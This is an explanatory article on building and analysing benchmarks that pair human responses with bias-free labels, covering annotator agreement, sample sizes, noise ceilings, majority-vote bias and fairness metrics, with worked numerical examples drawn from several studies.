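For the largest part of their evidence, Ying and colleagues applied most of this advice to published benchmarks. They took 30 items from each of nine tests, most of them about language and social understanding, and collected 2,685 trials from 117 respondents. In each trial, respondents gave a rating on one slider and then a confidence rating on a second.

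The researchers had to turn the ratings back into choices to compare them with the published keys. Where each option had its own slider, they took the option with the highest rating. For two-way questions, they checked which side of 50 the rating fell on, and for social support, they divided the scale into thirds (unsupportive, neutral and supportive).

| Test | Options | Trials that agreed with the key | Average answers per item |
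|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% | 10 |
| BigToM (other people's beliefs and actions) | 2 | 82% | 9.5 |
| Irony identification | 2 | 73% | 9 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% | 7 |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 73% | 22 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% | 11 |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 3 | 68% | 6 |
| Ambiguous story task | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Social support | 3 | 45% | 11 |

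Average agreement over the nine tests was 69.7%. Agreement on social support was 45%, a little above the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. The paper describes this result as below chance because it lists the chance level as 50%.

The first version of the paper reported average agreement of 63.5% across ten benchmarks and 240 participants. On 26.7% of its 300 items, fewer than half of the participants chose the answer in the key. The later results omit the tenth test, which asked whether two lines of film dialogue came from the same speaker. Removing that test can't alone explain the rise in average agreement to 69.7%, because agreement on it would have had to be about 8%. The sample or the scoring must also have changed, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

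Both versions give good reason to doubt that these keys describe what people typically answer, but they are weaker evidence about any single item. In the ambiguous story task, for example, each item has four human responses, so changing one moves the agreement rate by 25 percentage points.

### A wrong key, an unclear question or a human error

When people disagree with the bias-free label, the label may be wrong, the question may have more than one reasonable reading, or the people may have made a mistake. Only the mistakes are relevant to studying bias.

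Even a few errors in the key can noticeably inflate the measured rate of human error. For example, suppose people answer each of 100 yes-or-no items correctly 90% of the time, but the key is wrong on five items. People will disagree with the key 10% of the time on the 95 correctly labeled items and 90% of the time on the other five, because they are usually right. The measured error rate will be 14% instead of 10%, and about a third of the apparent mistakes will be correct answers that the key marks wrong.

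The pattern of answers can help explain why respondents disagree. Ying and colleagues found items on which respondents split into two camps, often with high confidence on both sides. One was "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one.", which the answer key lists as ironic. Confidence on both sides suggests that people read the item in different ways. On other items, such as whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue or swerve, respondents were unsure, which suggests that information was missing or the question was hard.

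A third pattern, in which nearly everyone confidently gives the same answer and the key has another, is harder to interpret. The key could be wrong, or everyone could have made the same mistake. The bat-and-ball problem produces this pattern even though its key is correct. Analyzing the responses can't determine which happened, so the builder has to recheck the key independently of them, by redoing the calculation, looking up the record again or asking a second panel that has better information.

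If the key still seems correct, the builder can next test the question by asking respondents to restate it in their own words, or by giving a new group a version with the missing context. If agreement rose from 45% to 85% when people saw the conversation around a remark, the question caused most of the original disagreement. Another test is to show people the reasoning behind the key and let them revise their answers. Someone who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem can see that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Someone who judged a remark sincere can't check that answer with arithmetic, and may reasonably keep it.

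Asking the same people again after a few weeks helps separate noise from stable views, as does checking whether the disagreement follows group differences, such as age or country. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) studies polarisation, where answers gather at opposite ends of a scale, and tries to attribute it to groups of annotators. Some variability remained in its estimates however many people answered, which the paper tentatively attributes to noise in the datasets. Group differences don't prove that everyone is right. People who have studied probability will answer probability questions differently from people who haven't, but the same answer key applies to both.

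Researchers call legitimate differences between annotators "human label variation" to distinguish them from annotation errors. Either can cause low agreement, so benchmark builders may be tempted to choose the explanation that suits their benchmark.

### How many respondents an item needs

If a share p of the population would choose an answer, and n randomly chosen people respond, the observed share will typically miss p by about

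standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 70% of the population would choose a given answer (p = 0.7), the standard error of the share observed in a sample is about 0.17 for 7 people, 0.08 for 30 and 0.05 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many people. With seven respondents and two possible answers, there is also a 13% chance that most respondents will pick the answer that is less popular in the population.

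Evaluations often rely on three to five annotators per item, well short of 30, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. That can be enough for a rough average. *SHOE* (2026), which tests a metric for descriptions of how people interact with objects, justifies five raters by a standard error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 4, which it describes as small enough to tell meaningfully different items apart. But the standard error of the difference between two items is larger, about 0.48, so their averages must differ by nearly a full point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

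More annotators are needed to describe the shape of the disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* found that its estimates of polarisation improved little beyond 20 annotators per item. Pandita and colleagues instead tested how many ratings a statistical test needs to tell a better model from a worse one. They resampled real ratings to create an ideal model that answers as people do and a second model with some of its responses altered at random, 30% in the main results.

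The best number of ratings per item depended on the metric and the material. In DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Three of the metrics that use the full spread of answers could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings, 100 for each of ten conversations. Accuracy against the majority vote needed 5,000 ratings. On a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, far fewer people per item were enough, and for accuracy it was best to collect one rating for each of many comments.

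The study also shows why the codes for individual respondents matter. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. One harsh rater can skew all 20, so 20 ratings from one person carry less information than 20 from different people. When Pandita and colleagues ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed sufficient for comparing accuracy, but they needed 2,500 once they took the batches into account.

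To estimate average bias over a type of problem, the builder of a dual-label benchmark usually does better to add items, with a few respondents each, than to collect more responses per item, provided the benchmark has plenty of respondents overall. To estimate how often people get a particular item wrong, the builder needs dozens of respondents for that item.

### The noise ceiling

Sampling error also limits how well a model of people can score. Even a model that predicted every item's true choice rate exactly would appear to make errors, because the benchmark compares its predictions with the observed shares, which scatter around the true rates. For an item with a true rate of 0.7 and seven respondents, the model's average squared error would be 0.7 × 0.3 / 7 = 0.03. The best score that any model could reach against such data is called the noise ceiling.

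Many studies score predictions by R², the share of the variation between items that the predictions account for. The variation in the observed shares has two parts. One is V, the variance of the true choice rates from item to item. The other is sampling noise, which equals the average of p(1 − p) over the items, written E, divided by n. A perfect model can account only for the first part, so

highest possible R² = V / (V + E / n)

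Say the true rates average 0.7 and have a standard deviation of 0.15 across items. Then V is 0.0225 and E is 0.1875.

| Respondents per item | Standard error at p = 0.7 | Highest possible R² | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With seven respondents per item, an R² of 0.45 would be about as good as a model can achieve, though it would look mediocre. If the items differ less from each other, V shrinks and the highest achievable R² falls further.

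Nobody knows the true rates, but a builder can estimate the ceiling by splitting the respondents to each item into random halves and correlating the two sets of shares. If the correlation is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the ceiling for the full sample as 2r / (1 + r). With 30 respondents in the example above, the halves would correlate at about 0.64, which again gives a ceiling of 0.78. Each random split gives a slightly different answer, so it is best to average over many splits.

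Accuracy in predicting individual answers has a different ceiling. If 70% of people choose the same answer, a model with no information about the respondent can be right at most 70% of the time, however many people are recruited. Information about the respondent can raise that ceiling. If the other 30% are largely the same people from item to item, a model given their earlier answers can do better, which is another reason to keep individual records.

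### Seven workers for each of 1,200 scenarios

GAIN's builders collected the human responses carefully, then decided against a single answer key. Each scenario describes a business goal, a company rule and a situation in which the two conflict. In one, the respondent must decide whether to build a custom feature for a large client who is about to leave, although company policy forbids customisation. Respondents can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. There are 50 basic scenarios in each of four fields (hiring, customer support, advertising and finance), and each comes in six versions, one plain and five with an added pressure such as a personal bonus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the scenarios under human review.

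Seven workers judged each scenario, making 8,400 decisions in total. Their agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Kawarada and colleagues take this as evidence that the dilemmas are real and have no single correct answer, and they reject the majority vote as an answer key. Instead, they compare the distribution of a model's choices with the distribution of human choices.

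Rejecting the vote was right, but the low alpha is weaker evidence that the scenarios are real dilemmas, because careless answers or confusing scenarios would also lower it. GAIN has some protection against both. It excluded workers who failed the attention checks, and three other workers had rated the scenarios 4.23 out of 5 for clarity. Alpha can also be low when most people prefer the same answer in every scenario. People complied with the rule in 71.8% of decisions on the plain scenarios. If that rate were the same in every scenario, alpha would be close to zero despite a clear general preference for complying.

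The alpha of 0.11 also allows a rough estimate of the noise ceiling, because alpha is approximately the share of variation in single answers that comes from differences between scenarios. With seven answers per scenario, the general Spearman-Brown formula gives 7 × 0.11 / (1 + 6 × 0.11), or about 0.46. A model that perfectly predicted people's true choice rate for each scenario would therefore reach an R² of only about 0.46. Raising that ceiling to 0.9 would take about 73 workers per scenario.

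The benchmark is much more reliable when it compares conditions. The reported results use 160 scenarios and 1,120 human decisions for each type of pressure. If these decisions were independent, the standard error of the 71.8% would be 1.3 points. The real error is larger, because decisions about the same scenario resemble each other, but it is small compared with the main effects. The share of people who broke the rule rose from 10.9% without pressure to 20.1% when they stood to gain personally and 33.4% when a superior or colleagues encouraged it. Under the personal incentive, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the rule in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases.

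GAIN has no bias-free label, so we can't tell from these data whether people or models chose better. The bonus was also imaginary, and people who admit they would bend a rule for a bonus may behave differently when offered a real one.

### Scripted respondents

Recruiting experts is expensive, so some researchers write programs that answer in their place. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) did this in *The Value of AI Advice* to test AI advisers for high-stakes decisions. They took the correct answers from datasets on heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs (the last is fictional). A script generated the expert's first decision, confidence and response to advice.

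One kind of scripted expert makes more mistakes about some groups. In the heart disease data, it is right 60% of the time for patients under 50 and 95% of the time for everyone else. Another kind makes more mistakes on particular cases. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the correct answers, then made the expert 100% accurate on the cases where the model was least confident and 60% accurate on the rest.

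Confidence follows rules as well. For some experts it equals the true chance of being right, shifted by a constant. When the AI contradicts the expert, the script combines the two parties' stated confidence into w, the expert's perceived probability that the AI is right. With the settings the researchers chose, their formula simplifies to

probability of accepting the advice = 1 / (1 + e^(−7.5(2w − 1)))

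An expert who thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being right accepts its advice half the time. At 60% the acceptance rate is 82%, and at 70% it is 95%. The form of this rule comes from earlier research on how real people respond to AI advice, but the researchers chose the settings themselves.

Scripts are good for checking whether a method works at all, because the researchers know exactly which biases they put in and can see whether the method finds them. They can also have a script repeat each decision 50 times, which cardiologists would not agree to do, and vary one trait at a time, such as overconfidence.

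As human response data, though, scripted answers are circular. The script takes the bias-free label and adds errors at a fixed rate, so comparing the answers with the label can only return that rate. If someone scripted the school judges to recognise 90% of group A's passing students and 70% of group B's, the analysis would find a gap of 20 points. If the scripted gap were 40 points, it would find 40. The scripted expert who excels at cases that are hard for a model raises a similar problem for research on teamwork. People and AI systems do sometimes have complementary strengths, but here the script builds them in before the test begins.

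The scripted experts also never get tired, misread a file or learn from the last case, and their mistakes are independent of each other within a group. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge that simulations may not capture the complexity of real experts and call for studies with human experts. Language models can simulate people using learned rules instead of written ones, but they still don't provide a record of what people did. It is sensible to debug the method on scripts first, then estimate the settings from a small group of real respondents, and then test on people who had no part in either step.

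### What to release

A benchmark's main file should have one row for each answer, because users can't recover individual answers from a majority vote. They can calculate the vote themselves from the rows. A few rows for the school example might look like this.

| Respondent | Student file | Stated chance of a pass | Confidence | Exam result | Label version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R017 | S204 | 80% | 60 | Fail | 1.0 |
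| R017 | S311 | 35% | 90 | Pass | 1.0 |
| R052 | S204 | 40% | 70 | Fail | 1.0 |

The version column is needed because keys change. If the school re-marks S204's exam and the student passes, R017's forecast changes from bad to good, and every published score that used the item changes slightly. The builder should issue the corrected key as version 1.1, explain the change and keep version 1.0 available so that others can reproduce older results.

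Users also need to know how the answers were collected. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) propose that every dataset come with a document modelled on the datasheets for electronic components. Builders complete it by answering questions about who collected the data, what crowdworkers earned, whether there was an ethical review, what errors and noise the dataset contains, and whether the raw data are available. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading the questions before collecting any data, since some problems can't be fixed later. For human responses, the builder should add the exact instructions and screens, the payment rule, the attention checks and the number of people excluded.

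Problems with consent can't be fixed later. Gebru and colleagues ask for the exact wording that people agreed to, and whether they can withdraw. Agreeing to take part in a study is different from agreeing to have one's answers published row by row. Replacing names with codes helps, but a long series of answers combined with age, occupation and town may still identify someone. It is safer to publish broad categories or to give the detailed file only to researchers who accept conditions. The deadline for withdrawing has to come before the release, because nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded.

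Finally, benchmark builders have to decide which items to withhold. Published items can end up in the training data of the systems the benchmark is meant to test, a problem known as contamination. The decision model Jev solved a famous probability problem but not an adapted version of it, which is what we would expect if it had memorised the original. GAIN reserves 960 of its scenarios for testing and 240 for development, which stops researchers from tuning their prompts on the test items. But the dataset is public, so later models may train on both parts.

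Either label in a dual-label benchmark can leak. Exposure to the bias-free labels makes a system look more accurate than it is, and exposure to the human responses makes it look more human-like. The builder should keep some items entirely private, along with both their labels, and score systems on them directly. A benchmark for predicting individuals should also hold back some respondents, because a model tested only on people in its training data may have learned their habits without learning anything that applies to other people.

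## Measuring human bias by comparing the two labels

With both labels, a researcher can subtract one from the other. The differences show much more than human responses alone about how far people's answers are from the right ones, in which direction they lean, and on which items.

### Three sources of error in numerical judgments

For a single quantity, the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. A benchmark has many items, and people's bias may differ between them, so the formula needs a third term for that variation.

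Write yᵢⱼ for respondent j's answer to item i, tᵢ for the item's bias-free label, and mᵢ for the average answer to the item. Each error has two parts:

yᵢⱼ − tᵢ = (mᵢ − tᵢ) + (yᵢⱼ − mᵢ)

The first bracket is the item's bias, bᵢ, which is the same for every respondent. The second is the respondent's answer minus the item's average answer. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, 2bᵢ(yᵢⱼ − mᵢ). These differences sum to zero across respondents, so the cross term vanishes when we average over them. For each item, this leaves bᵢ² plus the variance of its answers.

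The same step works again across items. The average of the bᵢ² equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the biases. If every item has the same number of respondents, then

mean squared error = (average bias)² + variance of bias across items + average scatter within items

Suppose three markers grade two exam scripts that both deserve 60.

| Script | Marks given | Average | Bias | Scatter |
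|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 54, 52 | 52 | −8 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 62, 58, 60 | 60 | 0 | 2.67 |

The average of the six squared errors is 34.67, the sum of three parts. The average bias is −4, and its square is 16. The two biases each lie 4 points from that average, which adds another 16. The scatter adds the remaining 2.67.

Each term needs a different remedy. Averaging over many markers removes the 2.67. Adding 4 points to every mark removes the first 16. Removing the second 16 requires finding out why the markers were harsh on script 1 in particular, perhaps because of its handwriting.

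A researcher could calculate only the scatter from the six marks alone, because the averages of 52 and 60 might be exactly right if script 1 is weaker.

The sampling error that sets the noise ceiling also inflates the two bias terms. From these marks, we would estimate the variance of a single mark at 4 (dividing by n − 1 instead of n). The average of three marks therefore has a sampling variance of 4/3, which makes the two bias terms together about 1.33 too high. This hardly matters compared with 32, but it would if the biases were small.

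### Group error rates in yes-or-no judgments

In the school example, the judges predicted a pass for 330 of group A's 500 students (66%) and 250 of group B's 500 (50%). You can calculate these rates without the exam results, and they look like bias. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) cites a US employment rule that presumes adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. Here the ratio is 50/66, or 0.76, so the judges would fail this test.

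But a difference in rates doesn't prove bias. If 330 of A's students and 250 of B's had gone on to pass, judges who got every student right would have produced the same figures. Equal rates don't prove fairness either. Suppose the judges had predicted a pass for 330 students in each group but still recognised only 210 of B's 300 passing students. The rates would match, but B's passing students would be no better off. Dong and colleagues give the example of the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. A team can meet the quota by interviewing weak candidates.

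The exam results show where the errors fall.

| Group | Passing students predicted to pass (true-positive rate) | Failing students predicted to pass (false-positive rate) | Predicted pass rate minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270/300 = 90% | 60/200 = 30% | 66% − 60% = +6 points |
| B | 210/300 = 70% | 40/200 = 20% | 50% − 60% = −10 points |

The judges were more generous to A's students, both those who went on to pass and those who didn't. Over all 1,000 students, the predicted pass rate is only 2 points too low, because the two groups' biases nearly cancel. A researcher who calculated only the overall average would find almost no bias.

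These rates don't show why the errors occur. The judges may be prejudiced against group B, or B's files may contain less useful information. Dong and colleagues note that people can judge one group worse without ill intent because they know less about it. Matched files that differ only in the student's group would help to tell the two explanations apart.

### Why a majority vote keeps a shared bias

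Averaging leaves a shared bias as it was, and with yes-or-no answers a majority vote can make the error worse.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, demonstrate this with images of white blood cells. Participants distinguished blast cells, which are cancerous, from other cells. Three specialists in blood pathology provided the bias-free labels for the 300 images. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% were blasts. In another, 57 students saw some balanced blocks and then blocks with either 10% or 90% blasts. The students knew the proportion before each block and received no feedback after practice. To simulate a crowd, the researchers drew seven judgments of each image at random and took the majority, repeating this 100 times.

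People missed more blasts when blasts were rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The crowd usually made fewer errors than individuals, but at this prevalence it missed even more blasts, and its miss rate rose as the number of votes increased from one to seven. At 90% prevalence, the same happened with false alarms.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three people independently has a chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability

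p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote is less likely to be right than a single person whenever p, each person's chance of being right, is below 0.5. If each person has a 30% chance of recognising a blast, a majority of three recognises it 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13%. In reality, some images are harder than others, and voting moves each image's label towards the answer most people give, right or wrong.

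Some of the prevalence effect is rational. Someone who knows that only one image in ten is a blast, and who wants to make as few errors as possible, should want stronger evidence before saying "blast". But leaning towards "no" is a serious problem when a missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, so the researcher has to decide which errors matter before calling it a bias.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images shown had known labels, and participants got feedback on those. The 290 participants fell into four groups, which differed in the share of blasts among the feedback images (20% or 50%) and in the type of answer people gave (yes/no or a probability). Balanced feedback, with 50% blasts, reduced misses but increased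 false alarms.

The other remedy was to recalibrate the probabilities. If p is the stated probability and f the corrected one, the formula is

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The researchers fitted α and β to the images with known labels, then applied the correction to the rest. They did this for each participant and then again for the averages of nine participants. Before the second correction, about three-quarters of the images that the crowd rated 29% to 43% likely to be blasts were blasts. With α = 1 and β = 1.67, for instance, the correction raises an average of 36% to 75%, so a blast that the crowd had missed is classified correctly.

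When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, crowds of nine answering yes or no missed 28% of blasts. Correcting individuals alone raised the miss rate to about 55%. With both corrections, crowds missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on only about 3% of the other cells. Both corrections depended on bias-free labels, and collecting more votes could not have replaced those labels. The bias also carried over to neural networks trained on the uncorrected yes-or-no labels, which missed 24% of blasts.

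More elaborate ways of combining answers have the same weakness. Truth-discovery algorithms estimate the right answers and each worker's reliability together. One of them, Dawid-Skene, starts from a rough guess at the answers, measures each worker's errors against that guess, estimates the answers again with more weight on workers who seem reliable, and repeats. If most workers share a bias, the few without it will seem unreliable and their answers will count for less.

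*Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) tested three such methods on two datasets that also have reference labels. In one, workers predicted whether each of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, with 20 workers judging each set of 50 defendants. In the other, workers judged whether each of 14,000 online comments was toxic. The gap in the table is zero when the method has the same true-positive and false-positive rates for each group.

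| Method | Reoffending: accuracy | Reoffending: gap | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 65.8% | 0.120 | 92% | 0.016 |
| Dawid-Skene | 66.3% | 0.136 | 93% | 0.051 |
| Learning from Crowds | 66.4% | 0.142 | 95% | 0.060 |

The two advanced methods were slightly more accurate than majority voting and had slightly larger gaps. Removing the workers who seemed unfair left some items with no answers. It also lowered accuracy, because many of those workers were accurate overall.

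Lazier and colleagues conclude that unfair workers are widespread, but they probably overestimate how common they are, because each worker in the reoffending study judged only 50 defendants. If 25 came from each group, an unbiased worker who predicted reoffending half the time would still show a gap in selection rates of more than 0.2 about one time in eight. Identifying a biased individual takes many more answers per person than showing that a group of workers is biased.

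### Measuring bias with few bias-free labels

An organisation may have thousands of past decisions by one judge, none with a known right answer, and expert labels for a few hundred other cases, so no case has both labels. Dong and colleagues address this by using a model that imitates the judge. Applied to the school example, their method has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict this judge's decisions from the student files. Exam results play no part yet.
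2. In each group, adjust the score at which the model predicts a pass, until it predicts c times as many passes as the judge did. This is meant to remove any bias that training added to the judge's own.
3. Run the model on the students whose exam results are known, to estimate what the judge would have predicted for them.
4. Calculate the model's true-positive rate in each group, subtract one from the other, and divide by c.

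With c = 1, the model predicts a pass for 66% of group A's students and 50% of group B's, as the judge did. Suppose 200 other students have exam results, and 60 in each group passed. If the model predicts a pass for 54 of the 60 in group A and 42 of the 60 in group B, the estimated true-positive rates are 90% and 70%, and the judge's estimated bias is 20 percentage points.

Dividing by c rests on a short argument. Among one group's passing students, consider those for whom both the model and the judge predict a pass. If the places where the model and the judge differ have nothing to do with the exam result, we can write their share in two ways:

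model's true-positive rate × precision = judge's true-positive rate × recall

Precision is the share of the model's predicted passes that the judge also predicted, and recall is the share of the judge's predicted passes that the model also predicted. Recall divided by precision is c, the model's number of predicted passes divided by the judge's. The model's true-positive rate is therefore c times the judge's, and the model's gap between groups is also c times the judge's gap.

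The proof assumes that the model has the correct mathematical form for the judge's decisions. The labeled cases must also come from the same population as the judge's cases. A judge who interviewed the students would know things that aren't in the files, and a model that uses only the files couldn't reproduce decisions based on that extra information.

The proof's conditions are stricter than they look, because they hold exactly only if the model copies the judge perfectly or the judge has no skill. Suppose the judge predicts a pass for some students who the model predicts will fail. The first condition requires these students to do as well in the exam as those who both predict will pass. The second requires them to do as well as those who both predict will fail. All three groups must then do equally well, so the judge can't tell strong students from weak ones. The case for the method therefore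 depends on how it performs in tests.

For the tests, Dong and colleagues took real records from four datasets and simulated the right answers and ten decision-makers. Each decision-maker recognised about 95% of the qualified men but only 54% to 90% of the qualified women, so the true gaps ranged from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The researchers deliberately broke their own assumption by using one kind of model to generate the right answers and another to imitate the decision-makers. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap, in points, when 20% of people in each group were qualified.

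| Dataset | Their method, 100 labels per group | Their method, 400 labels per group | Comparing selection rates | Predicting the right answers, 400 labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8.2 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Credit default | 12.9 | 8.9 | 24.8 | 10.2 |
| Promotion | 8.2 | 4.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| Hospital readmission | 8.1 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.5 |

The last column shows the obvious alternative, which is to train a model of the right answers on the few labels and compare the decisions with its predictions. On the credit data, it did nearly as well as the method, and slightly better with 100 labels per group. A third alternative, confident learning, assumes that errors are random among cases with the same right answer, and it was off by 23 to 25 points. The simulated decision-makers in these tests ranked women correctly but held them to a higher standard. In tests where they also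 ranked women wrongly, the method again did better than the alternatives or about as well.

An average error of 8 points is acceptable when measuring a judge with a 41-point gap, but too large for one with a 5-point gap. Much of the error comes from having too few labels. With 100 labels per group, only 20 belong to qualified people, and the true-positive rate depends only on those 20. Even if the model copied the judge perfectly, random sampling would produce an average error of about 9 points. The decision-makers were scripts, so the method still needs to be tested on real people whose biases researchers can check directly.

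### People and models against an optimal player

A group error rate shows who suffers from a mistake, but not at what stage of the judgment the mistake arose. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the gathering of evidence from the drawing of a conclusion from it.

The game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show red half the time. In each of 2 to 15 rounds, the player presses a button and sees its colour, though up to three of the buttons may be unavailable. At the end, the player names the button that favours red, and only this answer is scored.

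Bayes' rule gives the right conclusion. Each button starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for each red and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for each green. In one game from the study, button C showed five reds and two greens, A showed three reds and one green, and B and D each showed one red and one green. The weights are 0.76 for C, 1.17 for A and 0.36 for each of the other two, so A is the best answer, with a probability of 44%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered C at low reasoning effort and A at high effort.

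The optimal player always presses the available button that is most likely to favour red, and names the most likely button at the end. To show that no strategy wins more often in this game, the researchers worked backwards from the last round through all 490,314 possible tallies of colours. This player wins 41.7% of two-round games, 83.4% of 15-round games and 67.8% on average. Even perfect play loses about a third of the time, so counting every wrong answer as a human error would wrongly include losses due to bad luck.

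Fifty people took part, and the 46 who finished played 100 games each. They won about 61%, compared with an optimum that the researchers round to 68%. To separate the causes of the shortfall, the researchers calculated how often people would have won if they had always drawn the best conclusion from the evidence they gathered, which was 66.5%. People therefore lost 1.5 points by pressing less useful buttons and the other 5.8 points by drawing worse conclusions than their evidence allowed.

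| Player | Points lost in gathering evidence | Points lost in drawing conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Average of eight models, high reasoning effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People and the best models won about equally often, but people gathered evidence almost perfectly and lost points when interpreting it, while models with high reasoning effort did the reverse. On average, more reasoning reduced the eight models' losses by 10.9 points in interpreting evidence but only 3.0 in gathering it. These models date from 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems. The method applies to any system whose moves a researcher can record.

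The human figures have some limitations. The best participant won about 77% of games, which is more than the optimal player's average, so that result must partly reflect luck. The optimum also ignores mental effort, so some of the 5.8 points may not be errors by the standard of resource rationality, which takes that effort into account. The study used only one set of probabilities, and in other versions of the game, always pressing the most likely button is not quite the best strategy.

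### What errors in the bias-free label do

All these measures treat the bias-free label as correct, but it may contain recording errors, be a proxy for the outcome of interest, or be missing where past decisions kept the outcome from being observed. How much these problems distort the result depends on the measure.

In the exam example, suppose both scripts are labelled 63 when they deserve 60. The average bias becomes −7 instead of −4, and the first term of the error rises from 16 to 49. The other two terms don't change. If the label errors instead vary at random from item to item, they tend to cancel in the average bias but add their own variance to the second term, so people seem more uneven across items than they are. The scatter doesn't depend on the label, so neither kind of error affects it. Label errors are most misleading when people share them. If an expert panel had also given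 script 1 a 52, the measured bias would be zero.

Suppose the school misrecords 10% of exam results at random. The judges' measured true-positive rates fall from 90% to 86% for group A and from 70% to 67% for group B, and their false-positive rates rise from 30% to 39% for A and from 20% to 27% for B. The judges appear less accurate, but the gaps between the groups hardly change. If the school misrecords only B's results, the gap in true-positive rates widens from 20 to 23 points, and if it misrecords only A's, the gap shrinks to 16. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if label errors are more common in one group, a trained classifier that looks fair on the recorded labels has unequal true error rates.

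Label errors especially affect measurements for small groups. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels in several datasets, left the models unchanged, and measured calibration error, the distance between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On an income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed this error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. The same problem would arise with probabilities stated by people, because their calibration error is calculated the same way.

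When targets are rare, small label errors can also distort the measured miss rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cell images show blasts and people miss 51 of them. If the panel also wrongly labels 2% of the other 900 images as blasts, that adds 18 false blasts. People will correctly reject perhaps 17 of these, which then count as misses. The measured miss rate becomes 68 out of 118, or 58%, instead of 51%. Recalibration would spread such errors further, because it applies the α and β fitted to the faulty labels to every image.

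Each label affects the result more when there are fewer of them. With 20 qualified people per group, a single wrong label can shift a group's true-positive rate by up to 5 percentage points.

In the button game, a mistake in calculating the optimum would affect only the measured loss from gathering evidence, since the loss from drawing conclusions is calculated without that figure. If the researchers had put the optimum at 70% instead of 68%, people's measured loss from gathering evidence would have risen from 1.5 to 3.5 points. Even rounding 67.8% up to 68% adds 0.2 points to every player's loss.

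## Training and testing a decision system against bias-free labels

A school that wants software to predict exam results may have thousands of predictions by its teachers but few matching exam results. It then has to train the software on those predictions, and the software may learn the teachers' biases. Chatbots trained on people's preferences have a related problem, but here the software makes a yes-or-no decision that has a right answer.

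With a dual-label benchmark, researchers can measure how much of the bias in human responses carries over to a system trained on them. They split the items into a training set and a test set, train the system on the human responses to the training items, and score its predictions on the test items against the bias-free labels. To evaluate a fairness intervention (any change to the data, training or output meant to reduce discrimination), they run this procedure with and without it.

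Two baselines help to interpret the scores. The lower baseline is a system trained on the human responses without any intervention, and the upper baseline is a system trained on the bias-free labels. A good intervention moves the system's scores from the lower baseline towards the upper one. An institution that had bias-free labels for all its past cases could train on them directly, so the test matters most to institutions that lack such labels.

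Most fairness research has had only one label per item, so it has trained and tested systems on the same biased labels. This makes fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it does.

### Why fairness seems to cost accuracy

In the school example, a system that copies the judges' predictions perfectly gets 78% of the exam results right. A system that gets every exam result right matches 78% of the judges' predictions.

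The two scores limit each other for every other system too. For each of the 780 students on whom the labels agree, a system matches both labels or neither. For each of the 220 departures, it matches exactly one. If it is right about k of the 780, then

score on predictions + score on exam results = (2k + 220) / 1,000

Since k can't exceed 780, the two scores can't add up to more than 178%. A system that scores 95% on the judges' predictions can therefore score at most 83% on the exam results.

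A common fairness criterion, demographic parity, requires a system to give each group the same share of favourable outcomes. The judges predicted a pass for 330 students in group A and 250 in group B. A system that predicts equally many passes in each group must disagree with the judges about at least 80 students, so it can't score above 92% on their predictions. Researchers who have only those predictions will see accuracy fall as fairness improves, the so-called fairness-accuracy trade-off, even though some of the disagreements may correct the judges' mistakes.

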